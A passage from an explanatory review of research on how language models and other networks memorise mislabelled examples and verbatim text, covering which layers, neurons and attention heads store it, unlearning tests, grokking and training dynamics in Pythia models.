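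So the better a model generalises on a task, the deeper it tends to memorise the exceptions. A plausible reason is that a network with a good rule for recognising questions about places also applies it to the noisy ones, and later layers then have to override the result. If the network has learned no good rule for RTE, it has less to override and can move a noisy example towards its false label from the start.

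On such a task the network probably also memorises many of the correct labels. This could explain why the probes had more trouble telling noisy from clean examples in the language-understanding tasks, and why the two classes still overlapped for RTE and WiC at the layer where the noisy examples crossed. An early crossing on RTE may therefore reflect how a network handles a task on which it memorises nearly everything, more than how it stores exceptions. Dankers and Titov note the similarity between noisy and clean examples but do not test this explanation.

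Dankers and Titov tested the effect of the number of labels, because five of the six tasks with the deepest crossings had more than two. They cut each of these five tasks down to its two most common classes and trained the models again. The crossings moved about 0.85 layers earlier on average, but the tasks kept much the same order and still differed sharply from the language-understanding group. The number of labels therefore seems to explain only a small part of the pattern. The twelve tasks also differ in text length, subject and amount of data, and Dankers and Titov did not make one task easier or harder while holding those constant, so the link between a task's difficulty and the depth of its crossing remains a correlation.

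The result supports part of the late-layer hypothesis. On tasks that a model generalises well, noisy examples at first resemble their true class, much as the mislabelled pictures did in the image studies by Baldock and Stephenson and their colleagues. But the hypothesis doesn't hold in general, because on other tasks the noisy examples move closer to their false class in early layers. Even for TREC, where this happens late, replacing the bottom six layers was enough to keep the noisy questions near their true class. The false label comes to dominate in the late layers on such tasks, but much earlier layers already contribute to it.

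### A larger model

Dankers and Titov repeated the swapping and centroid experiments on OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers and over ten times as many parameters, training it once for each task. Memorisation was again spread over many layers, and the tasks came in a similar order. The rank correlations with the four smaller models were between 0.73 and 0.87 for the centre of gravity and 0.94 for the crossings. But the lowest layers now mattered much less. In the three tasks with detailed results, swapping a few layers did most to remove the false labels when those layers were in the middle of the network.

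In the thesis, Dankers suggests that this has to do with how fine-tuning changes a network. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning changes lower layers less than deeper ones, and the effect may be stronger in deeper networks. Dankers compared the hidden states before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers of OPT-1.3B had changed less than those of the small OPT model. By contrast, Pythia's earliest layers had changed the most, and its memorisation was also the most weighted towards the lower layers. Dankers suspects that Pythia's layer design, in which attention and the MLP run in parallel, is the cause, but did not test this.

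If that is right, the experiments may partly measure where fine-tuning changes a network most, regardless of what the network is learning. Fine-tuning can't store a label in a layer that it barely changes. The finding that early layers matter most would then depend on the model and the training method, though no single layer was enough in any of the five models. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is still small, so the depths found here may not apply to much larger ones.

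### From flipped labels to natural exceptions

All the results so far are averages over groups of noisy examples. Each false label could be stored in a single layer, with different labels in different layers, and the average would still look spread out. The results for single layers make this unlikely. If each label depended on just one layer, the errors from swapping the 12 layers one at a time should add up to about 100%. For OPT-125m on RTE, the first layer accounts for about 20% and each of the others rounds to zero. Even if each of those were just under the rounding limit of 5%, the total would stay below 80%. Some labels could still be confined to one layer, and Dankers and Titov did not trace individual examples. A whole layer may also be too coarse a unit, since it contains far more weights than a handful of labels would need.

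A more serious limitation is that natural exceptions differ from examples with randomly flipped labels. Dankers and Titov mention a sarcastic review, whose verdict is the opposite of what its words suggest. Its label is correct, and a model that learned to recognise sarcasm could predict it. A model can only memorise a randomly flipped label, so it may process the two kinds of example differently.

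Other chapters of the thesis look at exceptions that occur naturally in translation. Dankers took a million English sentences, each paired with translations into five languages, and measured how much probability models gave to the reference translation. The difference between the scores from models that had trained on a sentence pair and models that had not is a version of Feldman's memorisation score. For example, the Dutch translation of "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change" leaves out the adventure. This translation scored 0.80 with training on the pair and 0.22 without. For a nearly word-for-word translation of a sentence about leaving rows and columns empty, the scores were 0.85 and 0.55. A model has to memorise more of the first pair because it can't infer the omission from general rules of translation.

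Idioms are a clearer case, because a translator can't work out from the words alone that "kicked the bucket" means "died". If models stored natural exceptions as readily as flipped labels, training them on sentences with idioms should enable them to reproduce the translations well. They did slightly worse on these sentences than on others of the same length, whether or not they had trained on them. Dankers attributes this to translators' tendency to paraphrase idioms, which leaves less overlap between the original and the translation. The comparison controlled only for length, and the scores were small and averaged over whole sentences, in which the idiom may be just a few words. Still, the result differs considerably from that for the classifiers, which Dankers and Titov had trained until they fitted nearly every false label. Dankers also found that translation models often render idioms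 word for word.

These scores come from the models' outputs, so they don't show whether a natural exception drifts through the layers as a flipped label does. The type of training may also matter. Developers now seldom add a classification step to a model and more often train it to write out its answers, on many tasks at once. Dankers expects the lower layers to remain important with this training but thinks it could change the order of the tasks. For text that a model stores during its original training, Dankers considers the question of early or late layers still open, because studies published after the 2024 experiments reached conflicting conclusions.

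## Locating verbatim text in language models (2023–2026)

A classifier that has memorised a film review needs to produce only one label, but a language model reproducing a memorised passage has to get about 50 tokens right in a row, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers looking for the parts of the model responsible have pointed to the lower layers, the upper layers, small sets of MLP neurons and a single attention head. Others doubt that any particular part holds the text.

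These answers conflict partly because some are about which parts a model needs to recall a passage, and others are about which weights store it. A model can't recall a phone number without the final step that scores every possible next token, but it needs that step to produce any text, so this doesn't show where the number is stored. An attention head can also be necessary without storing the text. For example, a head might pass on information about the word "Subscribe" in the prompt, which an MLP in a later layer uses to produce the rest of a memorised newsletter. Switching off the head would stop the recall, even if the head treats every "Subscribe" alike and only the MLP's weights changed to store the newsletter. A part can also store text without being necessary for recall, if other parts store the same text.

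Ablation and activation patching show which parts of a model are needed to reproduce a text. To find where the model stores the text, researchers have to know which weights the text changed. For this they need either a text they added to the training data themselves or a second model that was never trained on the text.

### Lower-layer gradients and a head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 attention heads in each layer. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from the Pile. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages, which formed the memorised set. For comparison, they used 12,422 passages on which it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

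Stoehr and colleagues first replaced the tokens of each prompt, one at a time, with random ones. In one memorised passage, the sign-up text for a newsletter about Washington politics, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt cut the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5. The model then wrote different but mostly fluent text. On average, though, the continuations of memorised passages were harder to disturb than those of other passages. The researchers suggest that when a model has several almost equally likely continuations, a small change can make it switch from one to another.

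To find the weights involved, they computed the gradients of the model's error on the second half of each passage. They describe the lower-layer gradients as larger for memorised passages than for others in the abstract, but as smaller in one caption. Judging by the rest of the paper, memorised passages probably produce smaller gradients overall, with more of the gradient in the lower layers, while for other passages more of it is in the higher layers.

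Stoehr and colleagues then adapted an objective that Maini and colleagues had used on images:

objective = −(error on the memorised passage) + (change in the model's predictions on other passages)

Minimising the objective makes the model worse at the memorised passage while discouraging changes to anything else. The largest gradients for this objective were in the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the third head in the second layer, since numbering starts at zero). This matrix determines what information the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

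As a check, they trained the model on this objective for ten steps but changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients (roughly 85,000). The model forgot more of the memorised passages than when they trained all the weights, and it changed less on the other passages. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work. Replacing a memorised continuation with an alternative was harder than removing it, and leaving the other passages unchanged was difficult.

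Just before the model produced the first new token, head 2 attended mainly to distinctive words in the prompt, such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email". Its attention to tokens correlated at −0.97 with how common they were. Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model uses a passage's rare words to identify it and look up the rest.

However, they computed this correlation over all their passages, most of which the model had not memorised. The head may attend to rare words in any text, so it could help with recall without storing anything about a particular passage. They did not switch the head off to see whether recall stopped. When they patched activations at the most disruptive token of each prompt, other components stood out.

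Stoehr and colleagues considered their result consistent with *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2023), in which Haviv and colleagues found that the lower layers promote the memorised token. However, an idiom is only a few words long, and a model might recall it differently from a whole paragraph.

### Testing the methods on planted text

Changing a memory by editing certain weights is weak evidence that those weights store it. Hase and colleagues raised this problem for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Other researchers had claimed to find where a model stores a fact, and had supported the claim by editing only the weights they had found. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia summarise Hase and colleagues' conclusion as a lack of correlation between localisation and successful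 editing.

One explanation is that training one set of weights can override information stored in others. For example, if an early layer supplies "Paris" as the capital of France, an editor could train a later layer to produce "Rome" instead, leaving the stored fact unchanged. The same objection applies to the unlearning test on GPT-Neo. The weights with the largest gradients are those where a small change affects the output most, so training them should work well wherever the passage is stored.

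Chang and colleagues therefore designed two tests, both limited to MLP neurons, that do not rely on this kind of editing. The first used 156 sentences that were too recent to be in the models' training data, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they chose 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random across all layers and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether a localisation method could find those neurons.

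They compared five methods. "Zero-out" switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the error on the sentence rises. "Activations" ranks neurons by the size of their activation multiplied by the length of their output weights. "Integrated gradients" adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. The other two, "slimming" and "hard concrete", come from work on shrinking networks. They multiply every neuron's activation by an adjustable number, its mask value, and minimise

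error on the passage + λ × penalty on the neurons kept

The model's weights stay fixed. A higher λ makes the method keep fewer neurons, which should be the ones that matter most for the passage. Hard concrete also pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, because each neuron must end up either on or off.

In the second test, Chang and colleagues used passages the models had memorised in ordinary training. They switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage and counted how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also checked the other memorised passages, which a precise method should leave intact. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B when each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in a layer. In the planting test, 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence.

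| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods did much better than chance, and the two that search for a whole set of neurons at once did best in both tests. The two tests ranked the methods only roughly alike, although Chang and colleagues call the rankings consistent. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the activations method found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did but removed less of the target passage. When the methods could select only as many neurons as held the sentence, even the best method found just under half of those neurons.

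The first test checks whether a method finds where a sentence is stored, since the researchers knew which weights they had changed, while the second checks whether it finds the neurons the model needs. The same two methods did best on both tests, which suggests that the MLP neurons that store a text are often the ones the model needs to produce it. But the first test shows only that the methods can find a sentence researchers have planted in a few neurons, and ordinary training may not confine a passage that way. Chang and colleagues also treat the planted weights as solely responsible for the sentence, although the rest of the model could presumably already predict some of its grammar and common phrases.

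The damage to other passages tended to affect related texts. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's recall of other addresses, and the same happened among passages from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the neurons are shared, no method could remove one address by switching off neurons without harming recall of others.

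Chang and colleagues also used GPT-2-XL to test whether a single layer holds a passage. They switched off about 300 neurons, either spread over 47 of the 48 layers or all in one. Spreading them out removed more of the passage than concentrating them in any layer except the lowest, where switching them off also badly damaged the other memorised passages. Dankers and Titov got a similar result for false labels. But Chang and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so they couldn't confirm or rule out an important attention head.

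### Triggers scattered through the prompt

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may not store a passage as a unit. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training each in two separate runs on the same data, except that they inserted new passages at regular intervals in one run. Each passage was 256 tokens of web text published after the Pile was collected. The other run produced a control model that was not trained on the passages.

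The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages that the first model had memorised, so the first model did not need to store those tokens. Huang and colleagues also found that the models generally memorised longer stretches of natural text than of the same text with its tokens shuffled, and that they memorised more easily at later stages of training. Both findings suggest that a model uses its general knowledge of language when it memorises a passage.

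They then used activation patching to test which memorised tokens depend on the prompt. Before the model produced each token, they replaced the hidden state at one position and one layer of the prompt with one from random text. They did this for 50 planted passages in a 160-million-parameter model, and checked the pattern on 50 passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorised in ordinary training.

Many tokens in the continuation stayed the same wherever in the prompt Huang and colleagues made the replacement, and such tokens became more common as the continuation went on. They often depended on nearby text, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one or an object on its verb. In passages without clear structure, tokens tended to depend on more of the rarer tokens in the prompt, which fits the findings on GPT-Neo. Most dependencies ran through the middle layers. No single hidden state in the prompt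 controlled the whole continuation, so the researchers concluded that the model may store only some of the tokens and fill in the rest using general language ability.

The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. When the model produces the twentieth token, its input includes the 19 it has already produced. Those tokens could trigger recall of stored text, so a token that no longer depends on the prompt may still come from memory. In 2025, Lasy and colleagues similarly distinguished circuits, or connected groups of parts, that start recall from circuits that sustain it. Replacing one hidden state at a time can also miss a dependency if two positions in the prompt carry the same information. The quarter of tokens that the control model predicted is firmer evidence of general ability, but predicting the other three-quarters required having seen the passage.

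### Comparing weights that have and haven't seen the text

Huang and colleagues also used the control model to look directly for where the memorised passage was stored. They ran both models on the same prompt and transferred activations from the model that had memorised the passage into the control model. Transferring the last layer's hidden states made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, which shows that the two models' activations are largely interchangeable. However, the control model almost never went on to produce four memorised tokens in a row.

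They next tested each MLP separately. They first transferred its input but let the control model's own MLP process it, then transferred the output of the memorising model's MLP instead. The ratio they calculated is

R = (P_input − P_neither) / (P_output − P_neither)

Each P is the share of cases in which the control produces the memorised token. For P_neither, they transfer the same surrounding activations but leave the MLP's input and output unchanged. If P is 10% with neither transferred, 40% with the input transferred and 60% with the output transferred, R is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.6. The control's MLP, which never trained on the passage, can then achieve 60% of the effect of the memorising model's MLP. A low R means that the two MLPs do different things with the same input, so the memorising model's MLP probably stores something about the passage. They calculated R for attention in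 the same way.

The 160-million-parameter model has twelve layers, numbered from 0. R was above 50% for most of them, but fell to about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these components "likely store memorized information". This is better evidence of storage in the lower layers than gradients provide, because the comparison is with weights that were not trained on the text.

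They take the high values of R elsewhere as a sign that recall relies on general language ability. But they tested the layers one at a time, in two models that had started from the same weights. If training had stored a passage through small changes in all twelve layers, the control's version of any one layer would still behave much the same. A memory spread thinly across the network should therefore also give high values of R.

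In another experiment, the researchers froze the model's attention heads, so it had to rely on attention patterns learned from other text. It could still memorise passages. This suggests that attention can be necessary for recall even when other weights store the text. Attention may still store some text in ordinary training, when its weights can change.

Huang and colleagues also retested three methods from Stoehr and colleagues and Chang and colleagues for removing memorised passages from GPT-Neo 125M. They varied each 50-token prompt about a thousand times, by shifting where it began or ended or by replacing words with similar ones. After training on only the high-gradient weights, the model reproduced an average of 23 of the 50 memorised tokens when given the original prompt, but 36 when given the most successful shifted prompts. Switching off selected neurons was more effective, with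 averages of 4 and 14, but the model often repeated itself.

Part of the difference comes from comparing one attempt with the best of many, and some shifted prompts contained up to 20 extra tokens of the passage. Still, much of the text evidently remained in the weights. The high-gradient weights were important for recalling a passage from one particular prompt, but other weights also stored it.

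### Guessed and recalled text

Studies may also disagree about layers because they examine different kinds of passage. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested this idea in *Guess or Recall?*, using 64-token passages for which three Pythia models could produce the second half when given the first. They recorded each head's attention weights, which form a grid showing how much each token draws on every earlier one. They combined the grids in each layer into one and trained small convolutional networks, the kind used for images, to sort the combined grids into categories.

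If two categories of memorised text involve different attention patterns, a network should be able to tell them apart. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of dividing up the passages and scored each by its worst category, using F1, which combines how many of a category's passages the network found with how often it was right to put a passage there. The recitation, reconstruction and recollection groups that Prashanth and colleagues had proposed, with unmemorised text as a fourth category, scored 64.7%. The best division had only three categories and scored 89.0%:

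- **Guessed**: the model can produce the second half, but much of it follows from the first, for instance because it repeats or continues a pattern.
- **Recalled**: the model can produce the second half, and it does not meet the criteria for guessing.
- **Not memorised**: the model cannot produce the second half exactly.

The new division was still clearly ahead after Dentan and colleagues adjusted for three categories being easier to sort than four. Most of the gain came from no longer dividing passages by how many copies the training data contained. When they kept Prashanth and colleagues' reconstruction group and merged the other two, the score was already 87.7%. They concluded that memorising a passage from a few copies is not a separate mechanism.

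Huang and colleagues had come to a similar view by reading passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorised. About 6% of the sampled passages seemed to be very rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed a template, 21% were variants of more common texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined frequent phrases.

The labels "guessed" and "recalled" are stronger than the sorting method justifies. Dentan and colleagues labelled passages "guessed" mainly by how much the second half overlaps with the first. This repetition produces a diagonal stripe in the attention grid, because each token attends to its earlier counterpart, so a network can unsurprisingly recognise the category. But a model may have stored a repetitive passage anyway. "Recalled" covers everything else, which could include common phrases that a model can complete without having seen the passage. Running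 the passages through a model that never trained on them would show which ones it can guess.

Dentan and colleagues traced which parts of the grids had influenced the networks' decisions and found that different layers distinguished each category. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, guessed passages stood out mostly in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6. Recalled passages stood out in roughly the last six layers, where tokens attended strongly to the few tokens just before them. Unmemorised text stood out most in the middle layers.

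Dentan and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier findings. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025), Menta and colleagues switched off attention in the highest layers, which reduced verbatim recall while preserving the model's general performance. Dentan and colleagues argue that recall fell because recalled text relies on those layers. The lower-layer result of Stoehr and colleagues would then mainly concern guessed text. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in that study were code, whose strict syntax makes the continuation easier to predict.

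This may explain part of the disagreement, but the explanation has several problems. Dentan and colleagues do not show that the code passages alone produced the lower-layer gradients in GPT-Neo. Haviv and colleagues also found that lower layers were involved with idioms, whose endings usually can't be worked out from their opening words. Huang and colleagues planted web text and shuffled tokens that were not chosen for being predictable, and the most likely storage locations were again in the lower layers. Finally, the convolutional networks show where the categories look different, which is not necessarily where the model produces the text. Dentan and colleagues examined only attention and did not disable any part of the model.

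Another explanation is that lower-layer weights may store much of a passage, while the model still needs attention in the upper layers to combine that information with the last few tokens. Switching off the upper attention would then prevent recall without removing the text from the weights. Researchers could test this by planting passages in a model, finding the weights that changed, and switching off the upper attention in the same model, but nobody appears to have done so.

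The models behind these layer numbers were nearly all from the Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 families, so it is also unclear how far any of the numbers apply to other models. The 2026 comparison by Chen, Han and Miyao covers six families, but its tests of attention heads again show only what a model needs.

### Removing hundreds of attention heads

Many attention heads seem to contribute little to ordinary language modelling. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed such heads to test whether the model would still recall memorised text. They gave every head a switch and searched for a way to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The search did not use the memorised passages. The table shows how many passages each model continued exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token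 prompt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Passages reproduced, before → after | After removing as many random heads | WikiText perplexity, before → after | After removing as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 330 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 |
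| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 |

All three models lost most of their memorised passages and became slightly better at predicting WikiText. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark, LAMBADA, to choose which heads to remove, the search removed a different, smaller set, and the models still lost well over half the passages. Since removing different sets of heads had this effect, the researchers concluded that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads.

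At least one set of random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL is probably wrong. The removals covered 729 random heads in the WikiText experiment and 558 in the LAMBADA one, yet the reported counts are identical: 140, 330 and 910 passages for prompts of 16, 32 and 50 tokens. Each count is an average over five random selections, so a coincidence is very unlikely. The Pythia counts do differ between the two experiments.

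In the Pythia models, the choice of which heads to remove affected perplexity much more than it affected the reproduction of memorised text. With 50-token prompts, Pythia-6.9B reproduced 4,202 passages after the targeted removal and 4,310 after the random one. This does not fit well with the idea that the redundant heads have a special role in storing text. Exact recall may simply be fragile. If a model's chance of getting each token right fell from 100% to about 93%, independently of the other tokens, it would complete only about 8.5% of 32-token continuations, the same share that GPT-2-XL still completed.

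The better perplexity also does not prove that the models kept their general abilities. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected the heads using one part of WikiText and measured perplexity on another, so the selection may suit Wikipedia articles in particular. They report each selection's performance only on the benchmark used to choose it. But GPT-2-XL's memorised passages came from a broad collection of web pages, and a model that had become worse at other web text would also reproduce fewer of these passages.

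To look for a mechanism, they compared attention on memorised and unmemorised passages in GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B. Heads put over 95% of their attention on a single token 1.76 times as often on memorised text as on unmemorised text in GPT-2-XL, and 1.40 times as often in Pythia-2.8B. Different heads also attended to the same token more often on memorised text. The gap in score between the two highest-scoring next tokens was about four times as large as on unmemorised text. After the removal, this gap roughly halved on memorised passages and changed little on the others.

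Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro point out that these results are correlational, so they do not show that sharper attention causes the recall. They also did not match the two sets of passages for predictability, so the differences may partly reflect how easy the passages were to guess. The same may be true of the low entropy that Chen, Han and Miyao found on memorised text.

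## Which comes first in training, memorising or generalising (2017–2026)

Over thousands of training updates, a network may fit the rule or the exceptions first. This order and the order of the network's layers, which Dankers and Titov studied, do not determine each other. For example, a film-review classifier could learn early in training that "wonderful" is positive and only much later learn the false label of "a wonderful film", yet still store that exception in its lowest layers.

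Studies seem to disagree about whether models memorise or generalise first. Image classifiers learn general patterns before they fit false labels. Small transformers trained on arithmetic fit their training examples first and learn the rule thousands of steps later. In language models, verbatim memorisation and basic grammar seem to develop at about the same time.

### Patterns before noise

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. The networks had therefore learned patterns shared by the correctly labelled images before they memorised most of the random labels.

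The researchers also counted "critical samples", images whose predicted class changes when their pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice. If a network has many critical samples, its class boundaries run close to much of the data, which is necessary for fitting exceptions one by one. The share of critical samples rose greatly when the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting random labels.

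This order probably arises because thousands of correctly labelled cats push the weights in similar directions, while only one picture pushes them towards the false label on a particular cat. Another of the experiments fits this explanation. The researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data. The network classified some real images correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. When random noise replaced the images, success rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict, because the examples shared no pattern that could make some of them easy.

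The explanation also suggests that the order might reverse when a rule is useless until several parts of the network work together, because storing the examples may then be quicker. Many image patterns, by contrast, are useful as soon as a network has learned part of them.

### A rule that appears after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. Accuracy on new examples sometimes rose from chance to perfect long after the networks had overfitted the training set. They called this "grokking". The smaller the dataset, the more training the networks needed before they generalised.

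In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

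The trained network adds numbers by rotation, as if on a clock face with 113 positions:

1. It converts each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

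With only one value of k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so the scores for wrong answers largely cancel out.

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm partly from activations. The activations of the MLP neurons rise and fall periodically as the input numbers change, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula that uses just one of the five frequencies. They then confirmed the algorithm by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores raised the error considerably, while removing all frequencies except these five lowered it by 70%.

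Once they knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rule forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does by memorising alone. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should do little harm.

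| Epochs | Error on training pairs | Error on other pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

From epoch 1,400 the network relied more and more on the rule, even for pairs it had already memorised. Its accuracy on new pairs did not improve for another 8,000 epochs, presumably because the memorised solution still interfered with the answers. Accuracy then improved suddenly when the network lost that solution.

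Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rule fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours the rule even when almost no training error is left. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalise, and without any regularisation it never did. With enough training pairs, errors on the training pairs and on other pairs fell together, without the delay.

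In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed that the delay isn't limited to arithmetic by producing grokking on images, language and molecules. They also removed it from algorithmic tasks. They explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data just as well, but networks generalise best when their weights are of intermediate size. A network can therefore reach a low training error while its weights are still too large for it to generalise well.

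Restricted and excluded loss can't be applied directly to a language model. Computing them requires knowing the exact rule the network learns, and nobody can write down such a rule for ordinary text.

### Following passages through a language model's training

Eichin and colleagues instead followed how the loss on particular passages changed during training. They used six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for which copies saved throughout training were available. For each model they chose four groups of 32 passages, two memorised and two control, leaving out code and repetitive text. Like Prashanth and colleagues, they divided the memorised passages into recited ones, with more than five copies in the training data, and recollected ones, with five or fewer. They used the same threshold to divide the controls, which the final model does not reproduce, into duplicated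 and other passages. They took the memorised passages from Biderman and colleagues' list, some of which had failed when they repeated the extraction test.

At each training step, the model's weights change because of the texts in the current batch, weight decay and momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates. Eichin and colleagues calculate how much each of these changes the loss on a given passage:

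change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged over the step, and measures how strongly the passage's loss reacts to changes in the weights. The size of the update is how far that source moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the passage's loss fastest. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The contributions from all the sources add up to the total change in loss.

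Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of a passage's loss is 3 for weight A and 4 for weight B. The sensitivity is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the gradient barely changes during the step, three updates of equal size have very different effects:

| Source of the update | Change in A | Change in B | Size | Alignment | Change in the passage's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage itself | −0.010 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 | −0.03 |
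| An unrelated text | −0.008 | +0.006 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| A conflicting text | +0.010 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.6 | +0.03 |

The unrelated text changes the weights as much as the other texts do, but it doesn't affect what the model learned from the passage. The conflicting text exactly undoes that learning.

The same calculation works for a single layer or weight. It uses gradients, not activations, so it shows how training changes what the model has stored, but not what the model computes when it recalls a passage.

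For real models, Eichin and colleagues had to approximate. At each saved point in training, they simulated one update with the passages inserted into a batch of other training text, rather than tracking when each passage actually occurred. The results show what a passage would do to the model if it appeared at that point. The developers had not published the internal state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, so the researchers left out momentum and estimated the rest of that state.

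### Reinforcement and overwriting

In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited passages separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. Eichin and colleagues compared this timing with the model's scores on a test of whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The scores first levelled off around step 10,000, so the researchers suggest that memorisation happens during, or even before, the development of basic linguistic ability.

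The early separation is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. A passage with five copies at random points in the training data has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1% of training. At step 1,000, the model had probably not yet seen most of the recollected passages. Their loss may have been lower because they were easier to predict or because the model had seen similar texts. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected prose is often legal or religious text, and suspect that the model memorises slight differences between versions. Early in training, the model may have learned the wording these versions share, and learned the exact passage later.

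Eichin and colleagues next measured self-alignment, the alignment between a passage and the update that passage produces. For most of training it was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. Another occurrence of a memorised passage therefore tends to lower its loss more efficiently than another occurrence of a control passage does. But self-alignment also depends on the optimiser. If updates followed the gradient, every passage would have a self-alignment close to 1. The optimiser used for Pythia rescales each weight's gradient by its recent history, so the update points in a different direction from the gradient. Memorised passages may have higher scores because this rescaling distorts their gradients less, though the study does not explain why it would.

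The two kinds of memorised text differed most clearly in how other training data affected them. From step 256 onwards, updates from other texts were negatively aligned with recited passages, increasingly so until the end of training. Other data was steadily overwriting these passages, so the model needed repeated copies to keep them. Weight decay also worked against them. For recollected passages, the alignment with other data stayed close to zero, which could explain how the model kept them after seeing so few copies.

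Repetition alone doesn't explain the overwriting, because the alignment was also near zero for the duplicated controls. But the choice of passages may explain part of the result for rare text. Eichin and colleagues selected the recollected passages because the final model could reproduce them, which excluded any rare passages the model had learned and then lost to overwriting. The result shows how some rare passages survive, but it doesn't show that rare text is generally safe from overwriting.

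The researchers then tested whether these measurements could predict which passages the final model would reproduce. They trained a linear classifier on measurements from one point in training at a time. At step 10,000, its accuracy was 84.4% with the loss alone, 75.0% with the new measurements alone and 90.6% with both. Accuracy with both peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. In Pythia-6.9B, adding the new measurements raised accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

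The improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% is a difference of only eight passages out of 128. Half of the passages in the sample were memorised, a much higher share than in ordinary training data. If only one passage in a hundred were memorised and the classifier made errors at the same rate on both kinds, about nine in ten of the passages it flagged would be false alarms. The predictions suggest that the measurements are related to memorisation, but a developer could not yet use them to screen a training set.

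### Many layers, one necessary head

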